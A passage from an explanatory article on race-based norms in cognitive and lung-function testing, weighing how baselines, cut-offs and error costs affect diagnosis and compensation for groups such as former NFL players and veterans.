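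Norms for change are scarcer than ordinary norms because researchers have to test the same healthy people twice. *Derivation of Indices of Cognitive Change Among Hispanic Adults and Elders* (2024) used tests taken 24 months apart to test whether race and ethnicity help predict change. *Robust longitudinal neuropsychological norms in Spanish individuals with nonpathological Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* (2025) built norms from people whose biological markers showed no sign of Alzheimer's, since undiagnosed illness can lower a reference sample's scores.

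Practice complicates every comparison because people remember some of the material and know what to expect. The gain is usually larger after six months than after two years, so a correction based on one interval can be wrong for the other. Ill people may gain less than healthy ones, and a patient whose score stays level when most people improve may be getting worse. Someone who pursues a disputed claim through several examinations gets more practice than the people in the reference sample.

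### Who has a usable record

Most people who see a doctor about their memory have never taken a cognitive test. Those who have are mainly athletes, soldiers and research volunteers. But schools hold standardised achievement scores and armies hold recruits' aptitude scores, and either could serve as a rough baseline. Researchers have shown that people can be followed from school into later life. In *Cognition Four Decades After High School*, Manly, Hung and colleagues (2025) used telephone and online tests to measure memory, language and attention at about age 60 in a national sample of 12,530 Americans followed since high school.

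Clinicians rarely have anything so complete. Immigrants may have no records that an American examiner can interpret, and people who left school early may have none at all. School marks depend on the teacher and the school, so using them brings back the problem of unequal schooling. The people with the best records are likely to be those who had the most advantages. They would get the most accurate assessments, and everyone else would still need norms.

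A person can also fake a low baseline. An athlete may do badly on purpose in preseason testing so that a drop after a concussion will not keep him off the field. Suppose his real score is 54, but he deliberately scores 46 and then scores 44 after a concussion. On the same assumptions as before, his *RC* is −0.79, whereas with an honest baseline it would have been −2.37. Effort checks catch crude attempts more easily than a small, careful reduction. In a compensation claim the incentive is reversed, because the claimant gains from a high earlier score and a low present one.

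### Whether the substitutes rebuild race

Critics of using measured causes object that a detailed set of social variables can reintroduce race indirectly. On average they are right, because if schooling, income and neighbourhood explained the whole racial gap in scores, adjusting for them would lower the average expected score of Black people by exactly as much as a race norm does.

Race norms and norms based on school quality differ in whose expected scores they lower. Suppose half of group B went to schools as good as group A's and the other half went to poor schools. When healthy, the first half score the same as A and the second half score one standard deviation lower. A race norm lowers the expected score of everyone in B by half a standard deviation. A norm based on school quality leaves the first half's expected score unchanged and lowers the second half's by a full standard deviation.

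| Members of group B | Healthy people classed as impaired: race norm | School-quality norm | Ill people detected: race norm | School-quality norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good schools | 2.3% | 6.7% | 31% | 50% |
| Poor schools | 15.9% | 6.7% | 69% | 50% |

Both methods detect half of B's ill members overall, but the race norm misses most of the ill people who went to good schools.

*Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* checks how closely a substitute follows race by using eta-squared, the share of a measure's variation that lies between racial groups. For lifetime status among the 7,303 older adults, the published averages imply an eta-squared of about 0.18, so more than four fifths of the variation lies within the two groups. A single measure like this predicts a person's race poorly, although a learned model that combines dozens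 of them can do so much more accurately.

Measured causes also let people choose what to adjust for. In a compensation case, an examiner could adjust for bad schools but not for untreated high blood pressure.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. *Association Between Structural and Social Determinants of Health and Cognitive Functioning* used an index of disadvantage built from 37 indicators, including hardship, food insecurity, drug use and how often people were on guard in daily life. If an examiner used such an index in a legal claim, the defendant's lawyers would see the answers and could dispute each one. Lowering the expected test score for disadvantaged people would also make illness harder to find among those most likely to have it, because older Black adults with possible cognitive impairment had higher disadvantage scores than those without it.

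A short reading test requires much less information, and Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that it captures most of what neighbourhood data would add. But it does not replace race in the norms for tests of executive function. An examiner who drops race from those norms must either accept more false positives among Black people or find a better measure of what causes the gap in scores.

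## What the score is for, and which error costs more

Race norms give fewer healthy people a false diagnosis but miss more people who are ill than a common baseline does. The better choice depends on what the examiner wants to know and how much harm each error does. An examiner may take a low memory score as a sign that a man has lost ability, that he cannot manage his money now, or that he will develop dementia within a few years. These conclusions call for different baselines.

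| Target | Typical question | What to compare the score with |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Has his memory got worse since he was 40? | His own earlier ability, or the best estimate of it |
| Present ability | Can he drive safely or live alone? | The level that the task requires of anyone |
| Future risk | Will he develop dementia in the next five years? | What later happened to people with similar scores and characteristics |

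### Present ability

A man who has always been a dangerous driver is as much of a risk as one who became dangerous through illness, so his past is irrelevant to whether he should keep his licence. Freedman and Manly reject demographic adjustment for everyday tasks, even for age, and would compare him with people who currently drive without difficulty.

Silverberg and Millis (2009), in *Impairment versus deficiency in neuropsychological assessment*, tested this idea on people with traumatic brain injuries. They compared demographically adjusted scores with "absolute" scores, which show where a person stands among healthy adults in general. Freedman and Manly report that absolute scores correctly classified employment status 75.8 per cent of the time, against 63.6 per cent for adjusted scores. For employability, the figures were 63.5 and 54.8 per cent. Silverberg and Millis concluded that psychologists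 should use absolute scores alongside adjusted ones when predicting how someone will function.

Barrash, Stillman and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction of driving ability with neuropsychological tests*, had 83 people aged 65 or over drive a 45-minute route on real roads. Twenty-six had probable Alzheimer's disease, 33 had Parkinson's disease and the rest were healthy. Raw test scores explained 19.9 per cent of the variation in driving errors. Adjusted scores explained 11.3 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Even the raw scores left four fifths of the variation unexplained, so neither kind of score should be the only basis for deciding who keeps a licence. These studies adjusted for several demographic characteristics at once, so they do not show how much adjusting for race alone would weaken the prediction.

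A common standard is fair only if the test measures the same ability in everyone. Jerjes and Harding use the term measurement bias for cases where schooling, language or poor eyesight distorts the score itself. A good driver who has never taken a timed pencil-and-paper test might do badly on one and lose his licence for no good reason. By contrast, Freedman and Manly argue that the cultural bias in IQ tests also exists in the world where people have to cope. That is a reasonable defence of a test for an office job with a lot of reading, but less so for driving, where a road test can show whether someone drives well.

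Some programmes have to assess two things, and one score cannot measure both well. To get disability benefits from the US Social Security system, an adult needs a medical condition that severely limits her ability to work and that has lasted, or is expected to last, at least a year. On Freedman and Manly's principles, an examiner would use demographic norms to judge whether she has acquired an impairment and unadjusted scores to judge whether she can work.

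### Future risk

A prediction needs no comparison group. The test is calibration, meaning that about 10 per cent of people given a 10 per cent risk of dementia should develop it. As with the diabetes models, a group characteristic belongs in the calculation if it improves the estimates enough to change decisions.

A race adjustment therefore needs an estimate of how much more common dementia is in the lower-scoring group. *Contribution of life course cardiovascular risk factors to racial disparities in dementia* followed 4,159 white and 939 Black Americans (average age about 73 at enrollment). After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants had 1.37 times the odds of developing dementia compared with white participants.

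In the earlier two-group example, a given score was weaker evidence of illness in group B than in group A, by a factor of 2.1 in the odds. If members of B who come for testing have 1.37 times the odds of being ill as those from A, that offsets part of the factor, and the score that corresponds to a given risk is 2.9 T-score points lower in B than in A. Using B's own baseline would lower it by 5 points, and a common baseline would not lower it. Given the margin of error on 1.37, the right figure is between about 2 and 4 points.

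This calculation may be partly circular. Letang and colleagues suggest that some of the higher dementia rate among Black Americans may come from clinicians who misread healthy people's low scores as dementia. If so, the true odds ratio is lower than 1.37 and the right adjustment is closer to 5 points. Finding out would require diagnoses that do not depend on the disputed test scores.

### Estimating decline

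For decline, the examiner wants to know how far a person has fallen from an earlier level. A simple model of the score is

score = earlier ability + change + error

where change is negative if the person has got worse, and error is the luck of the day. Since nobody measured the earlier ability, the examiner estimates the change as

estimated change = score − expected earlier ability

Substituting the first line into the second gives

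estimated change = change + (earlier ability − expected earlier ability) + error

The norms affect only the term in brackets. If they overestimate how well a person would score when healthy, they show a decline that never happened, and if they underestimate it, they hide a real one. A result from before the illness shrinks this term, so a person's own earlier score is the ideal baseline.

A group-specific baseline improves the estimate when the gap between groups existed before the illness and is unrelated to it. Suppose everyone in group B went to poor schools, which lowered their scores by half a standard deviation in childhood. A common baseline would overstate every member's decline by half a standard deviation, and B's own baseline would be correct. The gap that Letang and colleagues found among young adults fits this account.

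If part of the gap between groups is due to disease, such as the damage that untreated high blood pressure can do to the brain's small vessels, then volunteers with undetected damage lower the scores that count as normal for their group.

### When the baseline hides the disease

Suppose B's reference sample averages 0.5 standard deviations below A's healthy mean, and undiagnosed disease in that sample accounts for 0.2 of the gap. The truly healthy members of B then average only 0.3 below A. If a typical healthy member of B falls ill and loses 1.5 standard deviations, he scores 1.8 below A's healthy mean.

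On group B's own norms, his expected score is 0.5 below group A's mean, which gives a decline of 1.3 and a T score of 37. A common baseline set at A's mean gives a decline of 1.8 and a T score of 32. The correct expected score is 0.3 below A's mean, which gives a decline of 1.5 and a T score of 35. With a cut-off of 35, he counts as healthy on B's norms and as impaired on A's.

The table extends this to everyone in B, on the assumption that the hidden disease is mild and widespread and so lowers the sample's mean without changing its spread.

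| Baseline for group B | Expected score, relative to A's mean | Healthy people classed as impaired | Ill people detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own norms | −0.5 | 4.5% | 42% |
| Correct for B | −0.3 | 6.7% | 50% |
| A's norms | 0 | 11.5% | 62% |

If the undiagnosed disease is instead concentrated in a few badly affected volunteers, it also widens the spread of scores, as in the earlier example of B's sample, and B's own norms miss even more ill people.

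The correction removes part of the effect that the test is supposed to detect, which epidemiologists call over-adjustment. It can happen when correcting for any characteristic. Freedman and Manly give the example of psychotic disorders, which often impair thinking for years before a diagnosis and can cut a person's education short. Norms based on people who left school at the same age then lower the patient's expected score because of the illness itself. A personal baseline can have the same fault. A score from age 60 is a poor guide to a woman's earlier ability if high blood pressure had already harmed her memory by then.

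A defendant could still argue that he should not pay for the hidden 0.2. The NFL agreement reduced awards for men who had had a stroke, but it did not exclude dementia caused by high blood pressure, so the league could not justify race norms by arguing that they removed this kind of loss.

### Evidence on the cause of the gap

No study has divided the gap in healthy people's scores into a part that existed before adulthood and a part that disease added later. The 0.2 above is an illustration, and the research gives only a rough sense of whether it is plausible.

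*Population intervention models of racial ethnic disparities in cognitive outcomes* estimated how scores would change if common risk factors disappeared. Eliminating high blood pressure produced the largest predicted gains, particularly in executive function and language among Black adults. The study's participants mostly reported their own conditions, and the model treated each condition as either present or absent. But the randomised trial SPRINT MIND supports a causal effect, because lowering systolic blood pressure below 120 instead of below 140 reduced new cases of mild cognitive impairment.

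The results were less clear in the dementia study that found the odds ratio of 1.37. Blood pressure did not explain the difference between Black and white participants, while body mass index accounted for 39 per cent of it. Body mass index, blood pressure, glucose and cholesterol together accounted for 29 per cent, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 60 per cent. When the researchers also adjusted for education, no single risk factor remained statistically significant.

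Post-mortem studies show that vessel disease in the brain is common, but not how often it goes unnoticed in volunteers. *Vascular contribution to cognitive impairment and dementia (VCID)*, a workshop report, describes autopsies of 112 Black adults, nearly half of whom had more than one type of vessel disease. The proportion is probably lower in a reference sample, because the volunteers are alive and usually younger.

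Among former football players, both explanations for the gap have some support. Alosco, Tripodis and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Effects of Racial Identity and Repetitive Head Impacts on Cognitive Function*, examined 27 Black and 41 white former NFL players with cognitive, behavioural or mood complaints. The Black players were on average four years younger, but scored eight points lower on a reading test, which suggests worse schooling, and had systolic blood pressure eight points higher. They also had less grey matter after the researchers adjusted for age, reading, schooling and cardiovascular risk. The sample was small, and the analysis had no comparison group of men who had not played, so it cannot show whether the Black players had lost grey matter or had always had less.

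A 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Memphis comes closest to testing over-adjustment in this population. It scored retired NFL players with a history of several concussions using both race-based and race-neutral norms. More of the Black players counted as impaired under the race-neutral norms. Cardiovascular risk was the only factor that significantly predicted impairment in attention, processing speed, learning and memory under those norms, and it was a weaker predictor under the race-based ones. The thesis concludes that race norms may obscure the effects of health disparities.

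Over-adjustment would produce that pattern, but it could also arise if cardiovascular disease harmed nobody. Suppose half the players are Black, and 60 per cent of the Black players and 40 per cent of the white players have high blood pressure. Suppose too that Black players score half a standard deviation lower purely because of their schooling. With a common baseline and a cut-off of 35, 12.2 per cent of healthy men with high blood pressure would count as impaired, compared with 10.4 per cent of those without it. High blood pressure would seem to predict impairment only because it was more common among the Black players, whose schooling had lowered their scores. Race norms would bring both figures to 6.7 per cent.

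Comparing Black players who have high blood pressure with Black players who do not would help separate the two explanations, because a race norm shifts both groups' scores equally. The thesis also had no test results from before the players' careers, so nobody could measure their decline directly. Concussion history did not predict impairment in any area, but all the men had had several concussions, which makes an effect hard to see. The results give good reason to suspect that race norms hide vascular disease, but they are too limited to show how much.

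### Setting the threshold from the costs

Even a perfect estimate of decline leaves some doubt about whether a person is ill, and someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the probability that he is ill. Classing him as ill costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> on average, where *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false positive. Classing him as healthy costs *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>, where *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of a false negative. The first is smaller when

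*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a case is above 1/10. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) brought this kind of reasoning into medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, because a false negative loses the benefit *B* and a false positive causes the harm *H*.

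Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot and has no further test to offer. In this invented example, half of untreated clots lead to a serious event, and a blood thinner prevents 80 per cent of those events but causes major bleeding in 4 per cent of everyone who takes it. For a patient who considers a bleed as bad as the event, *H* is 0.04, *B* is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.36, and the threshold is 0.04/0.40, or 10 per cent. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as the event, the threshold is 20 per cent. If the same evidence gives both patients a 15 per cent probability of a clot, the first should take the drug and the second should not.

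The threshold also depends on what is being predicted. If the patient has already had a clot and the question is whether to prevent another, Djulbegovic and colleagues compare the risk of recurrence with *H* divided by the share of events that treatment prevents, which is 0.04/0.8, or 5 per cent. Using 10 per cent would count the uncertainty about a future event twice.

In a compensation claim, a false positive means paying a healthy claimant and a false negative means refusing an ill one. Kaye (1987) explains in *Apples and Oranges* that if these errors are equally bad, a claim should be paid when the probability of illness is above one half, which matches the usual civil standard of "more probable than not". If refusing an ill claimant is twice as bad as paying a healthy one, the threshold falls to one third.

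Some compensation schemes deliberately favour the claimant. US law requires the government to give veterans the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a disability claim is in "approximate balance", according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*. The court in *Gilbert v. Derwinski* (1990) said that society had "taken upon itself the risk of error" out of gratitude to veterans. The rule decides who wins when the medical evidence is evenly balanced, without adjusting the evidence itself.

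A fixed cut-off implies a view about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody has stated one. Assume again that the illness lowers scores by 1.5 standard deviations. A T score of exactly 35 then multiplies the odds that a person is ill by 3.1. If half the people tested are ill, someone at the cut-off has a 75 per cent chance of being ill, so a rule that rejects everyone above it treats a false positive as about three times as bad as a false negative. If a quarter are ill, the chance is 51 per cent, and the same cut-off roughly matches the civil standard of proof. The NFL rule was more complicated because it required several low scores, but its strictness also depended on what proportion of the men who applied were ill.

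### Changing the norms or changing the cut-off

Critics of race norms often argue that missing dementia is worse than a false alarm. If they are right, that is a reason to move the cut-off for everyone. It does not show that healthy members of group B score as high on average as healthy members of group A, which is a factual question.

In the two-group example, using A's norms for both groups with a cut-off of 35 detects 69 per cent of ill people in B but only 50 per cent in A. Giving each group its own baseline and raising the cut-off to 40 detects 69 per cent in both. It also makes 15.9 per cent of healthy people in A false positives, the same rate as in B. Anyone who thinks that rate is too high for A has to explain why it is acceptable for B.

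A missed case may do more harm in B if its members wait longer for a second chance at diagnosis, but a common baseline is a clumsy way to allow for that. If the illness is equally common in both groups, a common baseline amounts to treating a missed case as 2.1 times as harmful in B as in A, relative to a false alarm. If the gap between healthy people's scores in the two groups were 0.2 standard deviations, the factor would be 1.35, and if it were 0.8, the factor would be 3.3. The extra weight would therefore depend on the gap in scores rather than on how much harm delay does. Openly setting a weight for each group would at least let people argue about the right number.

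Someone may also want equal error rates for their own sake, even if that means more errors overall. Wischmann, Logroscino and colleagues (2024), in *Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests*, measured this trade-off for age and education corrections. They simulated Italians aged 55 to 89 taking the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and chose cut-offs that wrongly flagged 15.9 per cent of healthy people overall.

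| | Everyone | Aged 85–89, 5 years of school | Aged 55–59, 17 years of school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild impairment detected, raw score | 85.1% | 98.4% | 30.2% |
| Mild impairment detected, corrected score | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Healthy people flagged, raw score | 15.9% | 64.8% | 1.1% |
| Healthy people flagged, corrected score | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The raw score found more cases in total because most impaired people were old and had little schooling, the group in which it flags almost everyone. Wischmann and colleagues conclude that raw scores are better if every case found counts equally, and corrected scores are better if the aim is equal accuracy across ages and education levels. The corrected scores are similarly accurate across these groups partly because the analysis assumes that mild impairment lowers everyone's score by 5.1 points, an average from studies in Portugal, Hong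 Kong and a Chinese American community.

The same trade-off would apply to race only to the extent that race, like age, is associated with both lower scores in healthy people and more disease. The odds ratio of 1.37 suggests a partial resemblance. Dementia prevalence in the simulation roughly doubled with every five years of age, so age predicts illness far better than race does, and dropping a race correction would add fewer detected cases than dropping an age correction.

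The relative harm of the two errors also doesn't settle what evidence the probability may rest on. Kaye discusses a well-known hypothetical in which a bus runs a woman down and her only proof against the Blue Bus Company is that it operates 80 per cent of the buses in town. Many lawyers think she should lose, although 80 per cent is well over one half. Kaye's explanation is that she could probably have found better evidence easily, and a court may hold its absence against her. A race norm likewise estimates a man's earlier ability from a statistic about other people. That may be the best estimate available when no other evidence exists. But if his school records or a reading test could provide better evidence, the side that relies on the group average should have to explain why it did not look for it.

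## What happened when race was removed: cognitive, lung and kidney tests

To judge which baseline is right, researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as a diagnosis, later decline, death or a direct measurement of the organ. Kidney specialists have the best evidence of this kind and neuropsychologists the weakest. The number of people whose classification changes, such as the 307 men in the NFL rescoring, shows only how much the choice of baseline matters.

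### The Montreal Cognitive Assessment

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a ten-minute test of memory, attention, language and drawing, scored out of 30. Doctors usually treat 26 or more as normal. *Classification statistics of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA)* (2022) compared the scores of 4,758 volunteers at US Alzheimer's centres with the diagnoses they received there. Of the volunteers, 3,650 were cognitively normal and 1,108 had mild cognitive impairment. The study classed scores of 26 or lower as impaired, one point stricter than the usual rule.

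| | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people correctly classed | 73.2% | 40.5% |
| Impaired people correctly classed | 83.1% | 90.8% |

About 23 per cent of the sample had mild impairment. If that rate held in each group, 48 per cent of the White people with low scores were impaired, compared with 32 per cent of the Black people with low scores. The researchers proposed counting scores of 25 or lower as impaired for White people and 22 or lower for Black people. Milani, Marsiske and colleagues, in *Optimal cutoffs for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment vary by race and ethnicity*, found that the best cut-offs were 25 for White, 24 for Hispanic and 23 for Black participants. Both studies used the same national database, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

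Even with separate cut-offs, the test would be less accurate for Black people than for White people. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the figures in the table imply that the average scores of healthy and impaired participants are 1.58 standard deviations apart among White participants and 1.09 among Black participants. Cut-offs that equalise the false-positive and false-negative rates within each group would then classify about 78 per cent of White people and 71 per cent of Black people correctly.

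The cut-offs also work badly outside the Alzheimer's centres, whose volunteers had an average of 16 years of education. According to HealthDay's *Lower Cutoff Points for Montreal Cognitive Assessment Needed* (2024), researchers at Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York tested 231 people aged 65 or over who had gone to a primary care clinic worried about their memory or thinking. Of these, 43 per cent were Hispanic and 39 per cent Black. A cut-off of 23, which suited Black volunteers in the national database, gave a false-positive rate of 79 per cent. The race-based cut-off did not work for the clinic's patients because they differ from the volunteers in schooling, language and health, even if they share a racial label.

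The MoCA makes a small allowance for schooling, which McCray, Bubu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Exploring the Efficacy of MoCA Score Corrections* as one extra point for people with less than 12 years of education. At Emory University, Goldstein tried a more direct measure, giving a picture vocabulary test to 130 Black and 877 White older adults. After adjustment for age, sex and vocabulary, race no longer had a significant effect on MoCA scores. With only 130 Black participants, the study may have missed a small effect, and it does not show whether using vocabulary helps doctors find more disease. In a larger sample, Schneider and colleagues found that race still improved predictions after accounting for reading.

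### Diagnosis and later decline

A clinical diagnosis is a poor check on cognitive norms because clinicians use cognitive tests to make the diagnosis. If the doctors at the Alzheimer's centres expected lower scores from Black patients, they would have diagnosed fewer of them, and the MoCA would then seem to flag too many Black patients. Jerjes and Harding cite a study of a racially diverse sample in which three ways of diagnosing mild impairment gave different rates and different associations with race.

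Later decline is a better check on test scores. *Clinical Manifestations*, the study of 717 older adults that found a balanced reference sample more useful than a mostly white one, also compared adjusted with unadjusted scores. The researchers sorted participants into three categories of impairment at the start, then tracked their memory and executive function on separate tests for up to three annual visits. Categories based on scores adjusted for age, sex, education and race predicted decline about as well as those based on unadjusted scores. Two years is a short time to observe decline, and the researchers did not test an adjustment for race alone.

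Researchers also disagree about whether healthy people of different races decline at the same rate. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference in decline between Black and White volunteers on any of 14 measures. The largest annual difference, on the MoCA, was 0.031 standard deviations in favour of Black participants. Because the analysis compared people whose clinical ratings had followed a similar course, it suggests that the tests track decline equally well in both groups, but it cannot show whether more Black participants became ill.

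*Derivation of Indices of Cognitive Change Among Hispanic Adults and Elders* seems to contradict this. Among 799 unimpaired older adults tested twice, race and ethnicity were associated with change on 10 of 13 tests. One likely reason is that the study included Hispanic participants, while Chan and colleagues compared only Black and White people tested in English. Another is that indices of this kind usually predict the second score from the first. As the earlier memory-test example showed, the predicted score is then slightly lower for people from a lower-scoring group with the same first score, even if both groups change at the same rate. Race can therefore help to predict a person's next score even if it doesn't affect how fast people decline.

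### Brain biomarkers

Scans and spinal fluid can reveal Alzheimer's disease without a cognitive test. In *Drivers of Below-Cutoff Scores on Bedside Cognitive Screening*, Aduen, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied 58 Black and 47 Hispanic adults in Florida whom specialists had found cognitively normal. Each had a brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Even with separate cut-offs of 22 for Black and 24 for Hispanic participants, 17 per cent of the Black and 40 per cent of the Hispanic participants scored in the impaired range.

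If hidden Alzheimer's disease caused these low scores, people with more amyloid should have been more likely to have them. Among Black participants, adding amyloid to age, education and neighbourhood disadvantage did not improve the prediction of low scores. Among Hispanic participants it improved the prediction slightly, but those with more amyloid were less likely to score low. Only about ten Black and nineteen Hispanic participants had low scores, too few for firm conclusions. An amyloid scan also cannot detect damage to small blood vessels, the hidden disease that critics of race norms worry about most.

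*Relationships of Cognitive Measures with Cerebrospinal Fluid* (Streitz, Mechanic-Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) combined four studies that included 495 Black participants with at least one biomarker measurement. The link between cognitive scores and spinal fluid markers differed between Black and White people, but the link between cognitive scores and brain imaging did not. Checking test norms against spinal fluid could therefore give a different answer from checking them against brain scans.

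### Why the cognitive studies disagree

Simulations can check test norms against true impairment, because the researcher sets who is impaired. Fiala (2023), in *Demographic Adjustment Is Not Demographic Correction*, generated 215,040 samples, each with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group. The gap between the groups could come from measurement bias, such as unfamiliarity with tests, or from a higher rate of impairment in the lower-scoring group. Demographic adjustment removes the gap from both sources. It made the test more accurate when bias was large and the groups had similar rates of impairment, but could make it less accurate when the rates differed.

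In slides from the same project, Fiala takes two simulated groups that differ in education and compares their scores, before and after adjustment, with "true" scores that contain no bias. The figures are averages over all the simulated conditions.

| Score used | Accuracy, everyone | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Raw score | 77% | 83% | 71% |
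| Adjusted score | 78% | 78% | 77% |

Adjustment improved the overall result by only one point, but it improved the result by six points in the lower-scoring group and lowered it by five in the other. A study that reports one figure for everyone may therefore find almost no difference between adjusted and unadjusted scores, because large differences within each group cancel out. In the extreme case where the lower-scoring group was 1.75 times as likely to be impaired, adjustment made its impaired members look 0.16 standard deviations better than equally impaired members of the other group.

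The simulation also tested one version of the proposal to replace demographic groups with measured causes. Adjusting scores for a person's risk factors for impairment reduced accuracy by 14 points, because it removed evidence of illness along with the bias. Combining the adjusted score with the risk factors as separate evidence worked better than any other method, and even better than the true score alone. This supports adjusting for bad schools but not for high blood pressure, which an examiner should instead treat as a reason to suspect illness. But some causes, possibly including poor schooling, both lower healthy people's scores and lead to disease.

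Researchers do not yet know how much of the racial gap in test results comes from bias and how much from illness. Until they do, studies whose samples have different mixtures of the two will continue to reach different conclusions about race norms, and each may be right about its own sample.

### Former NFL players and their comparison groups

*Demographic and Football-Related Characteristics Associated with Objective Cognitive Performance* (Lempke, Brett and colleagues, 2026) compared 295 former NFL players on seven online tests, each with a member of the public of similar age, race and education. The players did significantly worse on five of the tests.

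| Test | Players' average | Matched volunteers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention (per cent correct) | 69.0 | 83.6 | 1.20 |
| Memory for word pairs (out of 25) | 13.4 | 18.4 | 0.95 |
| Vocabulary (per cent correct) | 85.9 | 89.8 | 0.39 |
| Memory for image pairs (out of 24) | 13.4 | 14.6 | 0.26 |
| Matching symbols to numbers (number correct) | 56.0 | 59.5 | 0.22 |

Vocabulary usually holds up well after brain damage, so the vocabulary gap of 0.39 suggests the volunteers were somewhat more able to begin with. If that advantage carried over fully to the other tests, the gaps would shrink to about 0.8 in attention and 0.6 in memory for word pairs, and would disappear in the last two rows. The volunteers had also chosen to take an online test and may have tried harder. But the researchers left out eight players who reported Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and a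 smaller share of the players in the study reported mild cognitive impairment than in the larger group they came from, so the study may understate the harm to players in general.

Age, race and education predicted the players' scores much better than their concussion history or years of football did. Race was the strongest predictor of vocabulary and memory for images. When a settlement bases payments on test scores, the choice of norms can therefore matter more than the injury itself. These findings do not show that football is harmless, since every man in the analysis had played professionally, and players reported their concussions from memory, often decades later.

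The study does not settle whether those norms should include race. The researchers matched on race, much as a race norm would, and did not repeat the comparison without it. Doing so would require volunteers who resembled the players in everything except race, and independent evidence of which players were ill.

An earlier study shows how a comparison group can expose faulty norms. Alosco and colleagues scored 170 former players on norms without race and also tested 57 men with no symptoms and no history of head impacts. Under the norms, about 7 per cent of these men should have had an impaired score on any one test, but roughly 25 per cent did on learning a set of figures and 21 per cent on recalling a word list after a delay. Among the players, the rates were 21.8 and 44.7 per cent. On the norms alone, the players seem impaired on both tests, but they had impaired scores no more often than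 the comparison men on the figures and about twice as often on the word list.

Leaving out race probably explains only part of the excess among the comparison men, 37 per cent of whom were Black. If the racial gap were half a standard deviation, as in the two-group example, about 10 per cent of such a group would fall below the cut-off. Some of the men may have had undiagnosed illness, or the norms for these two tests may be too strict for men of this age, whatever their race.

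### Lung function: from separate equations to one

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The clinic divides the result by the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and a low percentage suggests disease. Until recently, the expected amount also depended on race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* describes two versions of the adjustment. Older equations multiplied the expected value by 0.88 for Black people and 0.94 for Asian people. The 2012 equations of the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group of researchers, made separate predictions for each racial group from data on its healthy members. They still gave African Americans expected values 10 to 15 per cent lower than white people's.

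In 2022 the initiative published GLI Global, a single set of equations for all patients. The initiative gave each group in the reference data equal weight, whatever its size, as in the equally weighted baseline in the earlier table of common baselines. The new expected values lie between the old ones for Black and white people, so the same test result now looks worse for a Black patient and better for a white patient than it did before. The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung specialists, recommended the new equations in April 2023.

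*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that, in hospital patients' records, the new equations put 22.8 per cent of Black patients in a more severe category and 0.3 per cent in a less severe one, compared with 0.2 and 19.3 per cent of white patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports a similar pattern at a hospital that serves many poor patients, where Hispanic patients, like white ones, got more normal results. Clinics in that study applied race loosely. Patients sometimes reported their own race and technicians sometimes guessed it, and the Black patients included immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean.

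### Which lung equations predict illness and death

*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the two GLI versions. It used records of 369,077 people from a US health survey, the UK Biobank, a long-running US study of heart disease and the national transplant register. For each version, the researchers calculated how often a person who later had a bad outcome had a worse lung result than a person who did not. This is called the C statistic, and it is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

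The outcomes included breathing symptoms, health care use, new lung disease, death from any cause, death from lung disease and death while waiting for a transplant. The two sets of equations differed by at most 0.011 on any outcome, so removing race barely affected how well they ranked people by risk.

Two sets of norms can rank people almost equally well and still disagree about who is ill, so similar C statistics do not show which cut-offs are right. It is more useful to compare the actual risks of people with the same lung function. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites several studies in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality in different racial groups. If healthy Black people naturally had smaller lungs, a Black person should have a lower risk than a white person with the same low result,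 because the Black person's result would be closer to normal. The same article cites evidence that race-adjusted equations led doctors to underestimate the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and to miss emphysema in Black patients.

### Who gains and who loses from the lung equations

Diao and colleagues estimated how the new equations would affect the 249 million people in the United States aged 6 to 79 who can complete a breathing test.

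| Classification | People whose classification may change |
|---|---|
| Whether the lungs are impaired | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.28 million |
| Severity of COPD | 2.05 million |
| Disability compensation for veterans | 413,000 |

If race is removed from lung tests, the number of Black people classed as having lungs that hold too little air, but no blocked airways, may rise by 141 per cent, while the number of white people classed this way may fall by 69 per cent. Annual disability payments may rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

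Suppose, for example, that the expected volume for men of a certain age and height used to be 3.8 litres for white men and 3.34 litres for Black men, and the new equations give 3.6 litres for both. The US Department of Veterans Affairs rates a man with 71 to 80 per cent of his expected volume as 10 per cent disabled and one with 56 to 70 per cent as 30 per cent disabled. Suppose also that a fire department requires applicants to have at least 80 per cent of their expected volume.

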